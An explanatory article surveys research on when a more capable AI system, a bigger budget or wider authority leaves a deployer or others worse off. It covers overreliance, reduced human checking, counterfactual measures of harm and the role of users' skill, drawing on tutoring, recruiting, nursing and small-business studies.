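# Whether too much AI capability, money or power in a deployer's hands can itself cause harm

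## What it means for more capability to cause more harm

A deployer of artificial intelligence is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, while the developer is the one who built it. Deployers have very different resources. One hospital runs a small program that flags suspicious scans; another runs a frontier model with access to every patient record and a staff to supervise it. Economists, psychologists and security researchers have described conditions under which a more capable system, a bigger budget or wider authority leaves the deployer, or somebody else, worse off than having less would.

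Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised trial with about a thousand high-school maths students, some of whom practised with a tutor that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the tutor raised scores on the practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%, compared with students who had never had it. Most of the exam loss disappeared in another group, whose tutor had prompts and guardrails that steered it towards giving hints instead of finished answers. Students therefore did worse on the exam after using the tutor that could do more for them. Both tutors used the same model, so the trial compares two amounts of help and doesn't show how a strong model would compare with a weak one. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) attributes the lower exam scores to how people learn, since working through a problem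 builds more durable knowledge than reading its solution. A trial with the newer GPT-5 found the same pattern. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that participants did twelve fraction problems with an assistant that already had the answers, then did worse and persisted less when it was removed for the last three.

### Deployers, grants and absorptive capacity

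The European Union's AI Act (2024) places legal duties on deployers, which it defines as any person, company, public authority or other body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. A student using AI for herself at home is therefore not a deployer under the Act. But she can still have more AI capability than she can check, just as a bank can, so a wider definition that includes personal use is more useful for questions of harm.

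A grant is any capability, resource or influence that a deployer receives to act with. Resources include money, computing power and staff, and influence covers authority, access and power over others. The excess is the part of a grant that makes outcomes worse than a smaller grant would have. A deficit is the amount by which a grant falls below the level at which harm is lowest.

That level depends on the recipient. In 1990, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave the name absorptive capacity to a firm's ability to recognise, assimilate and apply outside knowledge. Costa (2026), in *The Deployment Wall*, applies the idea to AI. He argues that because any firm can now rent a frontier model, differences in results must come from differences between firms. Costa works for a technology-services company and draws partly on his own engagements, so this is a plausible hypothesis from an interested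 party. For a deployer of AI, absorptive capacity means the ability to understand, check, secure and make good use of what it is given. A model that is more than a two-person clinic can handle can be less than a university hospital could use well.

### Levelling off, excess and net harm

People who say that more AI "doesn't help" may mean any of three things. Benefits may level off, so that each addition helps less than the last but does no harm. A larger grant of capability, money or power may do worse than a smaller one, which is excess. Or a grant may do worse than no grant at all, which is net harm, a stronger claim than excess. Evidence for one of these claims is often mistaken for evidence of another. Costa cites a finding that about 95% of corporate generative-AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit and loss. If that is right, companies spent a great deal of money for no measurable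 return, but the finding doesn't show that any of them would have done better with a weaker model.

A model by Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, makes it possible to see all three in one set of numbers. A worker has C units of time and spends t₀ units setting up each project. The AI attempts the project and succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−αs), where s is its scale and α measures how well scale turns into success on this kind of task. The worker then spends t units reviewing the output, and repairs a faulty one with probability 1 − e^(−t). The expected number of successful projects is

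R = (1 − e^(−αs−t)) × C / (t + t₀).

More review makes each project safer but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker chooses the t that looks best given her estimate of α. The table uses the illustrative values C = 100 and t₀ = 1, and compares a worker who knows α with one who believes it is twice its true value. One unit of scale is the amount at which the AI, working alone, succeeds nine times in ten.

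| AI's success rate alone | AI scale (units) | Successful projects, accurate worker | Successful projects, worker who overrates the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 33.4 | 33.2 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 35.6 | 33.8 |
| 25% | 0.12 | 36.9 | 32.7 |
| 30% | 0.15 | 38.5 | 30.0 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| 99% | 2.00 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

For the accurate worker, the first unit of scale adds 58 projects and the second adds 9. The gains level off but output never falls, so the relation is monotone. The output of the worker who overrates the AI first peaks at around 20% and then drops for a while. At 25% she completes fewer projects than she did with the weaker system but more than with no AI, so the difference is excess without net harm. At 30% she believes the AI succeeds about half the time, stops reviewing its work, and completes fewer projects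 than the worker who has no AI.

By 50%, nobody needs to review, so her mistaken belief no longer lowers her output. Overall, her output is non-monotone, since it rises, falls and rises again. In a U-shaped harm curve, by contrast, harm first falls and then keeps rising as the grant grows, as toxicologists find with some nutrients. The distinction matters for policy because a still stronger system might fix a dip in output.

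Each claim has been tested, but the evidence is of uneven quality. On levelling off, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned professionals to work without AI or with one of thirteen language models. The models' own output improved steadily with the computing power behind them, but the quality of the work people produced with their help stayed flat from one generation to the next. On excess, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a study in which people solved logic puzzles with no AI, with AI that was costly to ask, or with AI that was cheap to ask. Their unaided performance improved by 1.95, 1.66 and 1.32 correct items per minute, respectively. This order would be expected if excess capability does harm, but the gap between cheap AI and no AI reached only p < 0.10 on a one-sided test, so chance could account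 for it. All three groups also improved, so the smaller gain with cheap AI would count as harm only when compared with the gain without AI, not with how well participants did at the start.

### Harm compared with what?

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened to a person with what would have happened to the same person under a default action, such as giving no treatment. The harm of an action is its expected shortfall, counting only the cases in which the default would have turned out better:

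harm = E[max(0, U(default) − U(actual))],

where U is how well off the person ends up. Benefit is the mirror image, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals the change in the average outcome.

In their example, a disease kills half of those who go untreated. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while a strong drug cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rate is 80% with either drug. But the mild drug saves 30% of all patients from death and harms none, whereas the strong drug saves 40% and kills 10% who would have lived without it. An AI system can likewise raise a hospital's average results while harming some patients.

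Richens and colleagues also fitted a dose-response model to trial data on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic. Compared with the dose that had the greatest average effect, a somewhat lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and the average effect by 2%. This result comes from one drug and one fitted curve, but it shows how the last increment of capability, money or power given to a deployer can add little benefit and a lot of harm.

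Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default level of wellbeing. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level when an alternative would have led to a better one. This lets them separate harm from failure to benefit. Leaving no tip harms a waiter in America, where waiters can reasonably count on tips, but not in a country where nobody tips. Their companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), returns to the two drugs. They object to "no treatment" as the default because a hospital that treated nobody would then harm nobody, so they use a cure instead. Comparing each drug with the other and with no treatment, they find that the mild drug harms 16% of patients and the strong one 20%.

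Whether granting or withholding AI counts as harm depends on the baseline. If the baseline is no AI, withholding some or all of it can never count as harm. If the baseline is the best attainable result, almost every real deployment is harmful. Beckers and colleagues show that changing the baseline can reverse which option is less harmful. In their example, medication keeps a patient stable at half of full health, while surgery would cure her completely except for a small chance p of death. Measured against full health, the medication does harm of 0.5 and surgery does harm of p, so surgery is less harmful. Measured against her present condition, the medication does no harm and surgery does harm of 0.5p, so the medication is less harmful.

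Even within a single row of the table, the result depends on the comparison. At 25%, the worker who overrates the AI completes 0.9 projects more than she would with no AI, 1.1 fewer than with the smaller system, and 4.2 fewer than if she had judged the same system correctly. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reports a similar result for a judgement task taken from a large meta-analysis. People alone were right 55% of the time, people with AI 69%, and the AI alone 73%, so the combination was 14 points better than people alone but 4 points worse than the AI alone. Courts may also have to choose between comparisons. Beckers and colleagues imagine a hospital whose AI reads scans better than doctors do on average but misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what a human reader would probably have caught, while the hospital compares it with what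 its overall policy could have achieved. Anyone claiming that a deployer was given too much therefore has to identify a smaller grant that would have done better, and anyone claiming net harm has to show that making no grant would have done better.

### The free-disposal objection

Economists say an owner has free disposal when she can leave whatever she does not want unused, without loss. A deployer with free disposal can do everything with a larger grant that she could do with a smaller one. Her best option with the larger grant is therefore at least as good, so she cannot have too much.

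This argument is good, and the models support it when its premises hold. Qi and Wang prove that a worker who judges the AI correctly is never worse off when the AI gets stronger. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a fully rational user who combines her own evidence with an AI's is at least as accurate as either alone. Anyone who claims that more capability causes harm therefore has to say which premise fails. Four main candidates, alone or in combination, account for most of the proposed ways that too much capability, money or power causes harm.

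A deployer can only set aside what she knows to be useless, so misjudgement can make extra capability harmful, as in the table. Misjudgement often takes the form of overreliance, which means checking AI output less than its error rate warrants. Kong and colleagues study a subtler form, in which a user treats an AI's advice as independent evidence and so counts twice any evidence she and the AI share. A more capable AI can then lower her accuracy if the share of its evidence that she already holds exceeds 1 − β/2, where β is the weight she gives its advice. If she doesn't discount the advice at all, β is 1 and the threshold is one half.

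Kong and colleagues then estimated β from 643 people answering multiple-choice questions with an AI's help, and got 0.285, which raises the threshold to about 0.86. The overlap in that experiment was small. The AI raised accuracy by 21 points, though users missed some of the possible gain because they trusted it too little.

Qi and Wang doubt that experience will correct such errors, because people use one model for many tasks with different error rates, developers replace models within months, and users who overrule the AI seldom find out whether it was right.

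The objection fails when the costs fall on others, even if the user judges perfectly. Qi and Wang's worker uses an AI that her firm pays for. Suppose that the AI succeeds alone half the time, that a successful project is worth 1 to the firm and that each use of the AI costs 0.2. The worker sensibly stops reviewing and attempts 100 projects, of which 50 succeed. The firm earns 50 − 20 = 30, less than the 31.8 it would have earned with no AI. If she had spent 0.4 units reviewing each project, she would have attempted 71, and 47 successes would have given the firm a profit of 33. Employers sometimes make this worse. Qi and Wang point to press reports of firms that rate staff by how much they use AI tools, which penalizes staff for ignoring them.

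Some capabilities require access that an intruder can exploit. An assistant that answers questions about a company's mail needs a login to the mail, and an intruder can use that login even while the assistant is idle. Authority exposure is the data access, system reach and rights of action attached to a deployed AI system. It lasts until somebody revokes the access, and they first have to know that the access exists. Costa cites a finding that most corporate connections to generative AI lack single sign-on, the central login through which a company usually grants and withdraws access.

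Finally, other people react to what a deployer has, whatever she does with it. Robert Aumann and Bezalel Peleg described a market in which Alice brings twenty units of one good, Bob brings ten of another, and Alice goes home with four of hers and two of his. If she destroys half her stock first, her terms of trade improve and she goes home with five of each. This helps her because the goods are gone before trading starts. A state that builds a powerful system and privately decides not to use it gets no similar benefit if its rival can see only that the system exists.

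### Earlier accounts, and the line between excess and misuse

The idea that both too much and too little automation can cause problems is older than modern AI. *Humans and Automation* (1997), by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, distinguishes use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is an operator's choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, as when a pilot stops monitoring an autopilot. Disuse is neglect of automation, often after too many false alarms. An operator who switches off a sound warning system has in effect left herself with too little capability. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people left to run it. Of the four, abuse is closest to giving an operator too much capability, because someone else decides how much she gets.

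Luciano Floridi and colleagues addressed this theme for society as a whole in *AI4People* (2018), an ethical framework for AI in Europe. They treated underuse as a harm in its own right, with fear, ignorance and overreaction among its causes. They also warned that overuse and misuse can devalue human skills and weaken human responsibility and control. The framework offers principles and recommendations but gives no method for finding the point at which use becomes overuse.

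"Misuse" in Parasuraman and Riley's sense involves no bad intent, but much current writing on AI safety uses the word only for fraud, sabotage and attack. Excess is different from misuse in this later sense. A fraudster who runs a language model competently may have all the absorptive capacity he needs, and more capability lets him do more damage because he intends to defraud people. One test is to ask what would happen if the deployer became better at understanding, checking and securing the system. The harm would shrink if it came from excess, but would stay the same or grow if it came from deliberate misuse. One event can involve both misuse by a thief and excess on the owner's part, as when the thief breaks in through an assistant that the owner gave more access than she could guard.

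## How better AI assistance can weaken human checking

As an AI improves, the person who checks its work gets less out of each check. Suppose a clerk reviews an AI's decisions, and the AI's error rate falls from one in four to one in a hundred. She now has to open about a hundred cases to find one mistake, instead of about four. She therefore opens fewer cases, and the remaining mistakes are more likely to get past her.

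The final result gets worse only if her attention falls far enough. If the AI's error rate is ε and she catches a share r of the errors, a fraction ε(1 − r) of all cases ends up wrong. Replacing a first AI with a better one does harm when

ε₂(1 − r₂) > ε₁(1 − r₁).

Suppose the first AI errs in 25% of cases and she catches half of the errors, so 12.5% end up wrong. If the new AI errs in 15%, more cases will end up wrong only if she now catches fewer than one in six of its errors. People may well check less after an upgrade and still get better results. The formula leaves out the cases in which she overrules an AI that was right, and those matter a good deal.

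Whether the clerk relies too much on the AI depends on whose losses count. If she bears all the tedium of checking but little of the loss from an error, she may check as much as makes sense for her, even though that is too little to protect her employer's customers.

### A model of the inattentive recruiter

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who must decide whether a candidate is good. An AI gives her a score s between 0 and 1, with density a·s^(a−1) for a good candidate and a·(1 − s)^(a−1) for a bad one, where a is the AI's precision. The score is pure noise at a = 1 and approaches certainty as a grows. After seeing the score, she can either follow it or investigate and learn the truth, which takes effort that lowers her payoff by C, where C is less than one half. A correct decision is worth 1 to her, so she investigates only if her probability that the candidate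 is good lies between C and 1 − C. A more precise AI pushes that probability towards 0 or 1 more often, so she investigates less.

The table works this out for C = 0.1 and equal numbers of good and bad candidates.

| AI's accuracy alone | Candidates she investigates | Wrong decisions | Her payoff (accuracy minus effort cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (noise) | 100% | 0% | 0.900 |
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% | 0.910 |
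| 85% | 49% | 1.6% | 0.935 |
| 95% | 16% | 0.9% | 0.975 |
| 99% | 3% | 0.2% | 0.995 |

Replacing the 75% AI with the 85% AI adds about six wrong decisions per thousand. The recruiter prefers the 85% AI because she investigates 49 of every 100 candidates instead of 80. She knows exactly how good her AI is, unlike the worker in Qi and Wang's model who overrated hers. The free-disposal argument holds for her, since her payoff never falls, but not for the employer and the candidates, who suffer from the errors and gain nothing from the effort she saves.

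The model assumes that investigation always reveals the truth. This implies, unrealistically, that a recruiter with no AI is never wrong and that any imperfect AI lowers accuracy overall. Dell'Acqua says that if investigation were fallible, accuracy would still dip as precision rises, but would follow a J shape instead of a U. The same assumption also leads to the somewhat doubtful result that a recruiter who underrates the AI makes better decisions, because distrust makes her investigate and investigation never misleads her.

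### The experiment with 181 recruiters

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters from an online freelance platform and had each of them judge 44 job applications. He asked them to pick candidates for a software job on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an OECD survey of adult skills that includes maths test scores, so he had a correct answer for every candidate. He paid the recruiters their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

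He randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and told them what accuracy to expect. Software engineers had written the 75% and 85% algorithms for an earlier study, while the near-perfect system reported the true answer. The first twelve applications were practice, with feedback. The analysis covers the other 32 and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

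Each figure below for recruiters with an AI is the average for recruiters without one plus that AI's estimated effect. The ten-point score combines each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence in it.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Over 99% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct interview decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy score (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
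| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI did slightly better than those with the 85% AI. The gap in interview decisions is one percentage point, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.52). The gap on the ten-point score is about 0.2 points (p = 0.06 or 0.05, depending on the controls). The difference in time is much clearer, at about eleven seconds per application. Dell'Acqua found no reliable difference between the two groups in how often recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application.

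However, the time recruiters spent on each application does not fit the model well. In the model, people with no AI investigate most. In the experiment, they spent about as long on each application as people with the 85% AI. Only the 75% AI changed the time much, and it made recruiters slower, possibly because they were reconciling its advice with their own opinion. That would be a real effect of AI quality on attention, but "falling asleep" does not describe it well, because recruiters with the better AI were about as attentive as those with none.

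Popular accounts overstate the result. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* says recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none at all. But the estimates put the 85% group slightly above the group without AI, and even that difference could be chance. If the study's finding is real, the better AI helped less than the weaker one but did no net harm.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, makes the more basic objection that the AI would have done better alone. The better system would have been right 85% of the time by itself, but recruiters using it were right 74% of the time. They overruled about a quarter of its recommendations, and were wrong more often than right when they did. Recruiters with the weaker system overruled nearly half of its recommendations and were about as accurate as it would have been alone. Even with the near-perfect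 AI, people's refusal to take its advice lowered accuracy by about 15 points. Collins concludes that firms should take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive.

In terms of accuracy, the people with the AI that was 85% accurate relied on it too little overall, even if they also let some of its errors through. But an employer may have other reasons to keep a person involved. Dell'Acqua notes that applicants can tailor their résumés to get past an algorithm, and the EU's AI Act calls for human oversight of some systems. When a person has to stay involved, it still matters how attentive they are.

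Collins also doubts that the headline result would replicate. The instructions described the 85% AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the 75% AI as performing "well" with "some mistakes". Recruiters could have been reacting to this wording. If so, a firm could fix the problem by describing its good AI more modestly. Collins is more confident in the findings on time and effort. When he wrote in December 2024, the study was still a working paper and its pre-registration was under embargo, so he could not check which measure Dell'Acqua had named in advance as the main one.

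### When an unreliable AI becomes more proficient

Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, apply similar reasoning to work in which effort adds to output by degrees. A worker's total input is

x = e + h(s, a),

where e is her effort, s her skill and a the level of AI assistance. The function h rises with both skill and assistance. Input x produces output p(x), with diminishing returns, and each unit of effort costs her γ. If the AI always works, she tops up its contribution until another unit of effort is no longer worth γ. A better AI then saves her effort and never lowers output.

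Now suppose that the AI works with probability q and contributes nothing the rest of the time, and that she has to choose her effort before she knows which has happened. Write x₁ for her total input when the AI works and x₀ for her input when it fails. She sets her effort so that

q·p′(x₁) + (1 − q)·p′(x₀) = γ.

A more proficient AI raises x₁, where her effort now adds less, so she cuts back. That lowers x₀, because nothing makes up for her missing effort when the AI fails. Output goes up in the good case and down in the bad one. The bad case outweighs the good one if A(x₁) is greater than A(x₀), where

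A(x) = −p″(x)/p′(x).

Economists call A absolute risk aversion because the same ratio measures dislike of risk when p is a person's utility from money. In production, it measures how fast the returns to further input diminish. Theorem 2 of Aouad and colleagues covers a worker who would make some effort without AI. Greater proficiency always raises output if A falls with x, but if A rises with x, it lowers output until she stops making any effort, after which it can raise output again.

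A task with a definite end is likely to have a rising A. One example is p(x) = 2x − x² up to x = 1, where the job is complete and output stays at 1. Suppose the worker starts with no skill, effort costs 0.4 a unit, the AI works 80% of the time, and its contribution is added to hers.

| AI proficiency | Her effort | Expected output | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
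| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Her payoff rises while output falls. This is no accident of the numbers: with a more proficient AI she could keep her old effort and do at least as well as before, so she changes her effort only if that suits her better. If she alone enjoys the output, nobody is harmed, and she has bought some leisure at a good price. If a patient or a client depends on it too, that person loses a sixth of the output and gets none of the leisure. (Aouad and colleagues find that a user's own welfare can also fall in the long run once her skill depends on practice.)

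Better reliability can have the same effect. In a variant of the model, output rises in proportion to input until the job is complete. Each unit of effort adds 1 to output and costs 0.3, and the AI can complete the whole job when it works. If it works 69% of the time, an unskilled worker does the entire job herself and output is 1. At 71%, she leaves the job to the AI and expected output drops to 0.71. Aouad and colleagues prove that the proportional loss from a more proficient AI can be arbitrarily large for some costs and reliability levels, but the proof doesn't show how large the loss typically is.

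How often the paradox occurs depends on how often A rises in real work. A falls for logarithmic and power functions, so for these a more proficient AI always helps. Aouad and colleagues think a rising A is more natural in production than in theories of utility, but for some of the standard production functions they cite, A rises only over certain ranges. They argue from the shapes of these functions, not from measurements of work done with AI.

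If the worker can see whether the AI has failed before she decides how hard to work, output never falls as the AI becomes more proficient. If she can tell only imperfectly, output still falls at first.

### Advice that stops people looking further

Kong and colleagues prove that an AI's evidence never makes a fully rational user less accurate, but their proof assumes that the user's own evidence is fixed. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) lets the user decide how much evidence to gather after hearing the AI's advice, and the guarantee no longer holds.

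In their main example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 1 for a low-risk patient, 3 for a severe one and −3 for one it would injure, and doing nothing is worth 0. Of her patients, 30% are low-risk, 10% are severe and 60% would be injured. She can order tests first, which cost more the more uncertainty they remove, as measured by Shannon entropy. Without AI, testing is worthwhile because her decisions are worth 0.364 per patient on average and the tests cost 0.244, leaving a net value of 0.120.

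Then she gets an AI that identifies every severe case and never raises a false alarm. She treats the 10% it flags, which is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.300 per patient. Among the others, one in three would gain 1 from treatment and two in three would lose 3. A perfect test would improve her decisions by 0.33 for each of these patients but would cost 0.64, and no weaker test is worth its cost either. So she stops testing and treats nobody else. The value of her decisions before costs, which Chen and colleagues call gross utility, has fallen from 0.364 to 0.300 (about 17.6%), while net value has risen from 0.120 to 0.300.

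The AI made no mistakes, and neither did the doctor by her own reckoning. Severe patients are better off, because her tests used to miss some of them. So are the patients whom treatment would injure, some of whom she used to treat by mistake. Low-risk patients whom testing would have picked out for treatment are worse off. Whether the AI is harmful overall depends on how the 0.244 saved on testing is used. If the hospital spends it on other patients, it may do more good than before. If the doctor just goes home earlier, she saves effort and the patients she no longer tests bear the harm.

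AI advice can make decisions worse only under fairly narrow conditions. Chen and colleagues prove that it never does so when there are just two possible states of the world, such as ill or healthy. In that case, advice can change how much a doctor investigates but cannot draw her attention away from a different question. In a second example, with four categories of patient, advice draws attention towards a common, low-stakes category and away from three serious ones, but the loss is only about 0.6%.

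Whenever some AI signal is harmful, Chen and colleagues can construct a series of increasingly informative signals along which decisions first get worse and then get better. Decisions are best when the AI reveals everything. As in the other two models, harm occurs when the AI is good enough to discourage people from checking but not good enough to replace their checking.

### How far the wider evidence agrees

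Research on automation found a related trade-off long before language models. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments on the degree of automation, which is how much of a task a machine takes over, from gathering and analysing information to choosing an action and carrying it out. With more automation, people did better in routine operation and had a lighter workload, but they understood less of what the system was doing and did worse when the automation failed. These problems were most likely to appear once the machine went beyond analysing information and began to recommend or choose actions.

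These results support the claim that people with more automation cope less well when it fails. They do not establish that more automation makes results worse overall, because that also depends on how often the automation fails. If a system fails once in ten thousand operations, a small gain on each routine operation can outweigh a bad response to the failure, unless the failure is a crash. Onnasch and colleagues also compared amounts of automation, not levels of accuracy, so their finding is more relevant to how much a deployer should delegate than to how good the AI should be.

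The broadest evidence on people working with AI is a 2024 meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone. These losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and combinations did relatively better at creating content. Combinations also tended to do worse than the AI alone where the AI was better than the person, but to outperform both where the person was better. Dell'Acqua's recruiters fit this pattern, which supports Collins. But doing worse than the AI alone doesn't show that the AI was too capable, and few experiments test whether people do better with a weaker AI.

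In safety-critical work, people who don't catch an AI's errors can perform much worse than they would without it. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), researchers describe their experiment, in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how worrying each one was. When the AI's predictions were most accurate, participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than they did without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. The loss from a very bad prediction was nearly twice the gain from a very good one. If every prediction were either very good or very bad, about 64% would have to be very good for the gains to offset the losses.

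The researchers say that lack of effort does not explain the result. Participants didn't hand the decision over to the AI, but they could not reliably tell when it was wrong, even in cases that nurses handled easily without it. Its prediction seems to have changed how they saw the patient, so rewarding effort might do little to reduce this kind of overreliance. The study varied the AI's accuracy from case to case and did not compare a better system with a worse one. It therefore shows that people can miss an AI's mistakes, but not that they are more likely to miss them when the AI makes fewer.

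Other comparisons favour the better AI. In Dell'Acqua's own experiment, the near-perfect system raised correct decisions by about ten points over the 85% one. In a customer service study by Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), cited by Aouad and colleagues, an algorithm shortened the time to deal with customers only when its quality was high. In a study of restaurant inspections that Dell'Acqua mentions, using an algorithm helped but a more sophisticated one added nothing. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* reports similarly flat results from successive language models. Levelling off therefore has better support than decline. A dip at intermediate quality follows from reasonable assumptions, but the best-known experimental case for it rests on a p-value of about 0.05 in a comparison that nobody appears to have repeated.

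### Designs that restore attention

Dell'Acqua suggests that some firms may want a lower-quality AI or, preferably, one customised to keep people engaged. But deliberately using a worse system has drawbacks. In his experiment, recruiters with the 75% AI spent an extra eleven seconds on each application, and the results were ten points below what the 85% AI would have achieved alone.

He also mentions stronger incentives. In his model, doubling the reward for a correct decision halves C, the relative cost of checking. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, lowering C from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts wrong decisions from 4.1% to 1.6%. But a manager has to know which decisions were correct to reward them, and often finds out late or never. Incentives also help only people who can spot an error when they look for one, and the nurses often could not.

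Another approach is to make people think before they see the answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people commit to their own decision first, wait for the AI's advice, or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, as one would expect from the models, since the user makes the extra effort and others get much of the benefit. If a deployer lets staff choose their own tools, the staff may avoid the ones that keep them alert. Aouad and colleagues propose similar friction for language models, such as limits on use or clarifying questions before an answer, and cite ChatGPT's study mode as a step in that direction.

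An AI could also indicate where it is likely to be wrong. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, a worker who can see a failure before choosing her effort suffers no loss from a more proficient AI, so well-calibrated warnings should help. But Chen and colleagues show that making advice easier to understand sometimes lowers the quality of decisions, because people become more likely to stop looking for further evidence. They recommend that deployers track follow-up tests, reviews of records and searches as well as final decisions. A hospital that sees testing fall after it installs an AI can then ask whether the missing tests were useful.

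In the nurse study, some participants saw the patient's vital signs with the relevant data marked but no prediction of risk. The marks helped when the AI was right and misled when it was wrong, in both cases less than the predictions did. Adding the marks to a prediction made no significant difference, so they may protect judgement only if the deployer leaves the prediction out. AI Frontiers argues that a deployer can check this by testing staff and AI together, with separate results for cases in which the AI does well, does poorly and fails, because an average can hide the rare case in which everyone makes a serious mistake by following the AI.

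## How a user's skill decides whether AI helps or harms

An AI that is right 40% of the time can help a user who throws out its mistakes and harm one who acts on them. How much a deployer gains from a system therefore depends on how well she does the task alone and how well she recognises a bad answer.

Suppose she gets a share p of cases right alone, the AI gets a share g right, and she recognises a share d of the AI's errors. She redoes the cases in which she spots an error and accepts everything else. With AI, the share of cases she gets right is

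g + (1 − g) × d × p,

provided that the AI's errors are no harder for her than other cases. The AI harms her if this is less than p. If she can't spot any errors, it harms her whenever it is less accurate than she is.

| User | Alone | With an AI that is right 90% of the time | With an AI that is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who spots no errors | 50% | 90% | 40% |
| Expert who spots every error | 80% | 98% | 88% |
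| Expert who spots no errors | 80% | 90% | 40% |

The better AI narrows the gap between the novice and the discerning expert from 30 points to 8, while the weaker one widens it to 48. The expert who trusts the weaker AI loses the most, because her work was better to begin with. Knowing how to do a job therefore protects a user only if it also helps her see when the AI has done it badly.

### AI advice for small businesses in Kenya

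*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as poultry farms and internet cafés. The researchers recruited them through Facebook advertisements from May 2023. The median participant was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. The researchers gave 322 owners free access to a GPT-4 business mentor on WhatsApp, which answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other 318 received business guides from the International Labour Organization. Earlier research suggested that few people read such guides, so the trial comes close to comparing AI advice with no advice.

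On average, the AI made no detectable difference to an index of revenue and profit. Otis and colleagues had planned in advance to split the owners by how well their businesses were doing before the trial. In the lower half, the AI did net harm, reducing performance by 0.09 standard deviations, or nearly 10% of revenue or profit (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.15). In the upper half, it raised performance by 0.19 standard deviations, or about 15%, but the interval runs from a slight loss to a gain of 0.38. The evidence of harm is firmer than the evidence of benefit, with p-values of 0.02 for the lower half and 0.09 for the upper half after a correction for multiple tests.

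The explanation changed between versions of the paper. In the 2024 draft, the researchers thought that weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, finds that weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar advice but acted on different parts of it. Everyone received generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or buying advertising, alongside more specific ones. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers say that weaker owners tended to follow the generic advice, which cut their margins without bringing in enough new customers. Stronger owners found ideas that suited their business. One rented out gaming accessories in his internet café, and another sold cold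 drinks to people waiting at a car wash.

The data support only part of this account. Among weaker owners, 41% of those without AI described offering discounts or advertising, and the share was about 12 points higher among those with AI. But 55% of stronger owners without AI also described doing so, and their businesses were doing better. Discounts and advertising can't be bad for every business, so the harm must have come from using them in the wrong place, or from something else the survey missed. The researchers also didn't directly test whether owners could tell good advice from bad. Weaker owners may have recognised the better ideas but lacked the money to carry them out.

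Otis and colleagues can rule out some simpler explanations. Among owners who used the mentor, the median number of messages sent was nine in the lower half and eight in the upper half, so weaker owners didn't neglect it. The AI's effect was also not detectably different for the roughly 36% of owners who already used ChatGPT every week. The study's main limits are that owners reported their own revenue and profits, and that the researchers followed them for only about two months after introducing the AI.

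### Why beginners gain more in other jobs

Customer support shows the opposite pattern. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied a company that gave its support agents an AI assistant in stages. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14% on average and by 34% for novices and less skilled agents, but did little for the most skilled. The later version of the paper, which covers 5,172 agents, puts the average gain at 15% and finds that the most experienced and skilled agents got slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The company did not assign the assistant at random, so the estimates come from comparing agents who got it at different times. Noy and Zhang's experiment on professional writing, which Aouad and colleagues cite, also found that weaker workers gained more.

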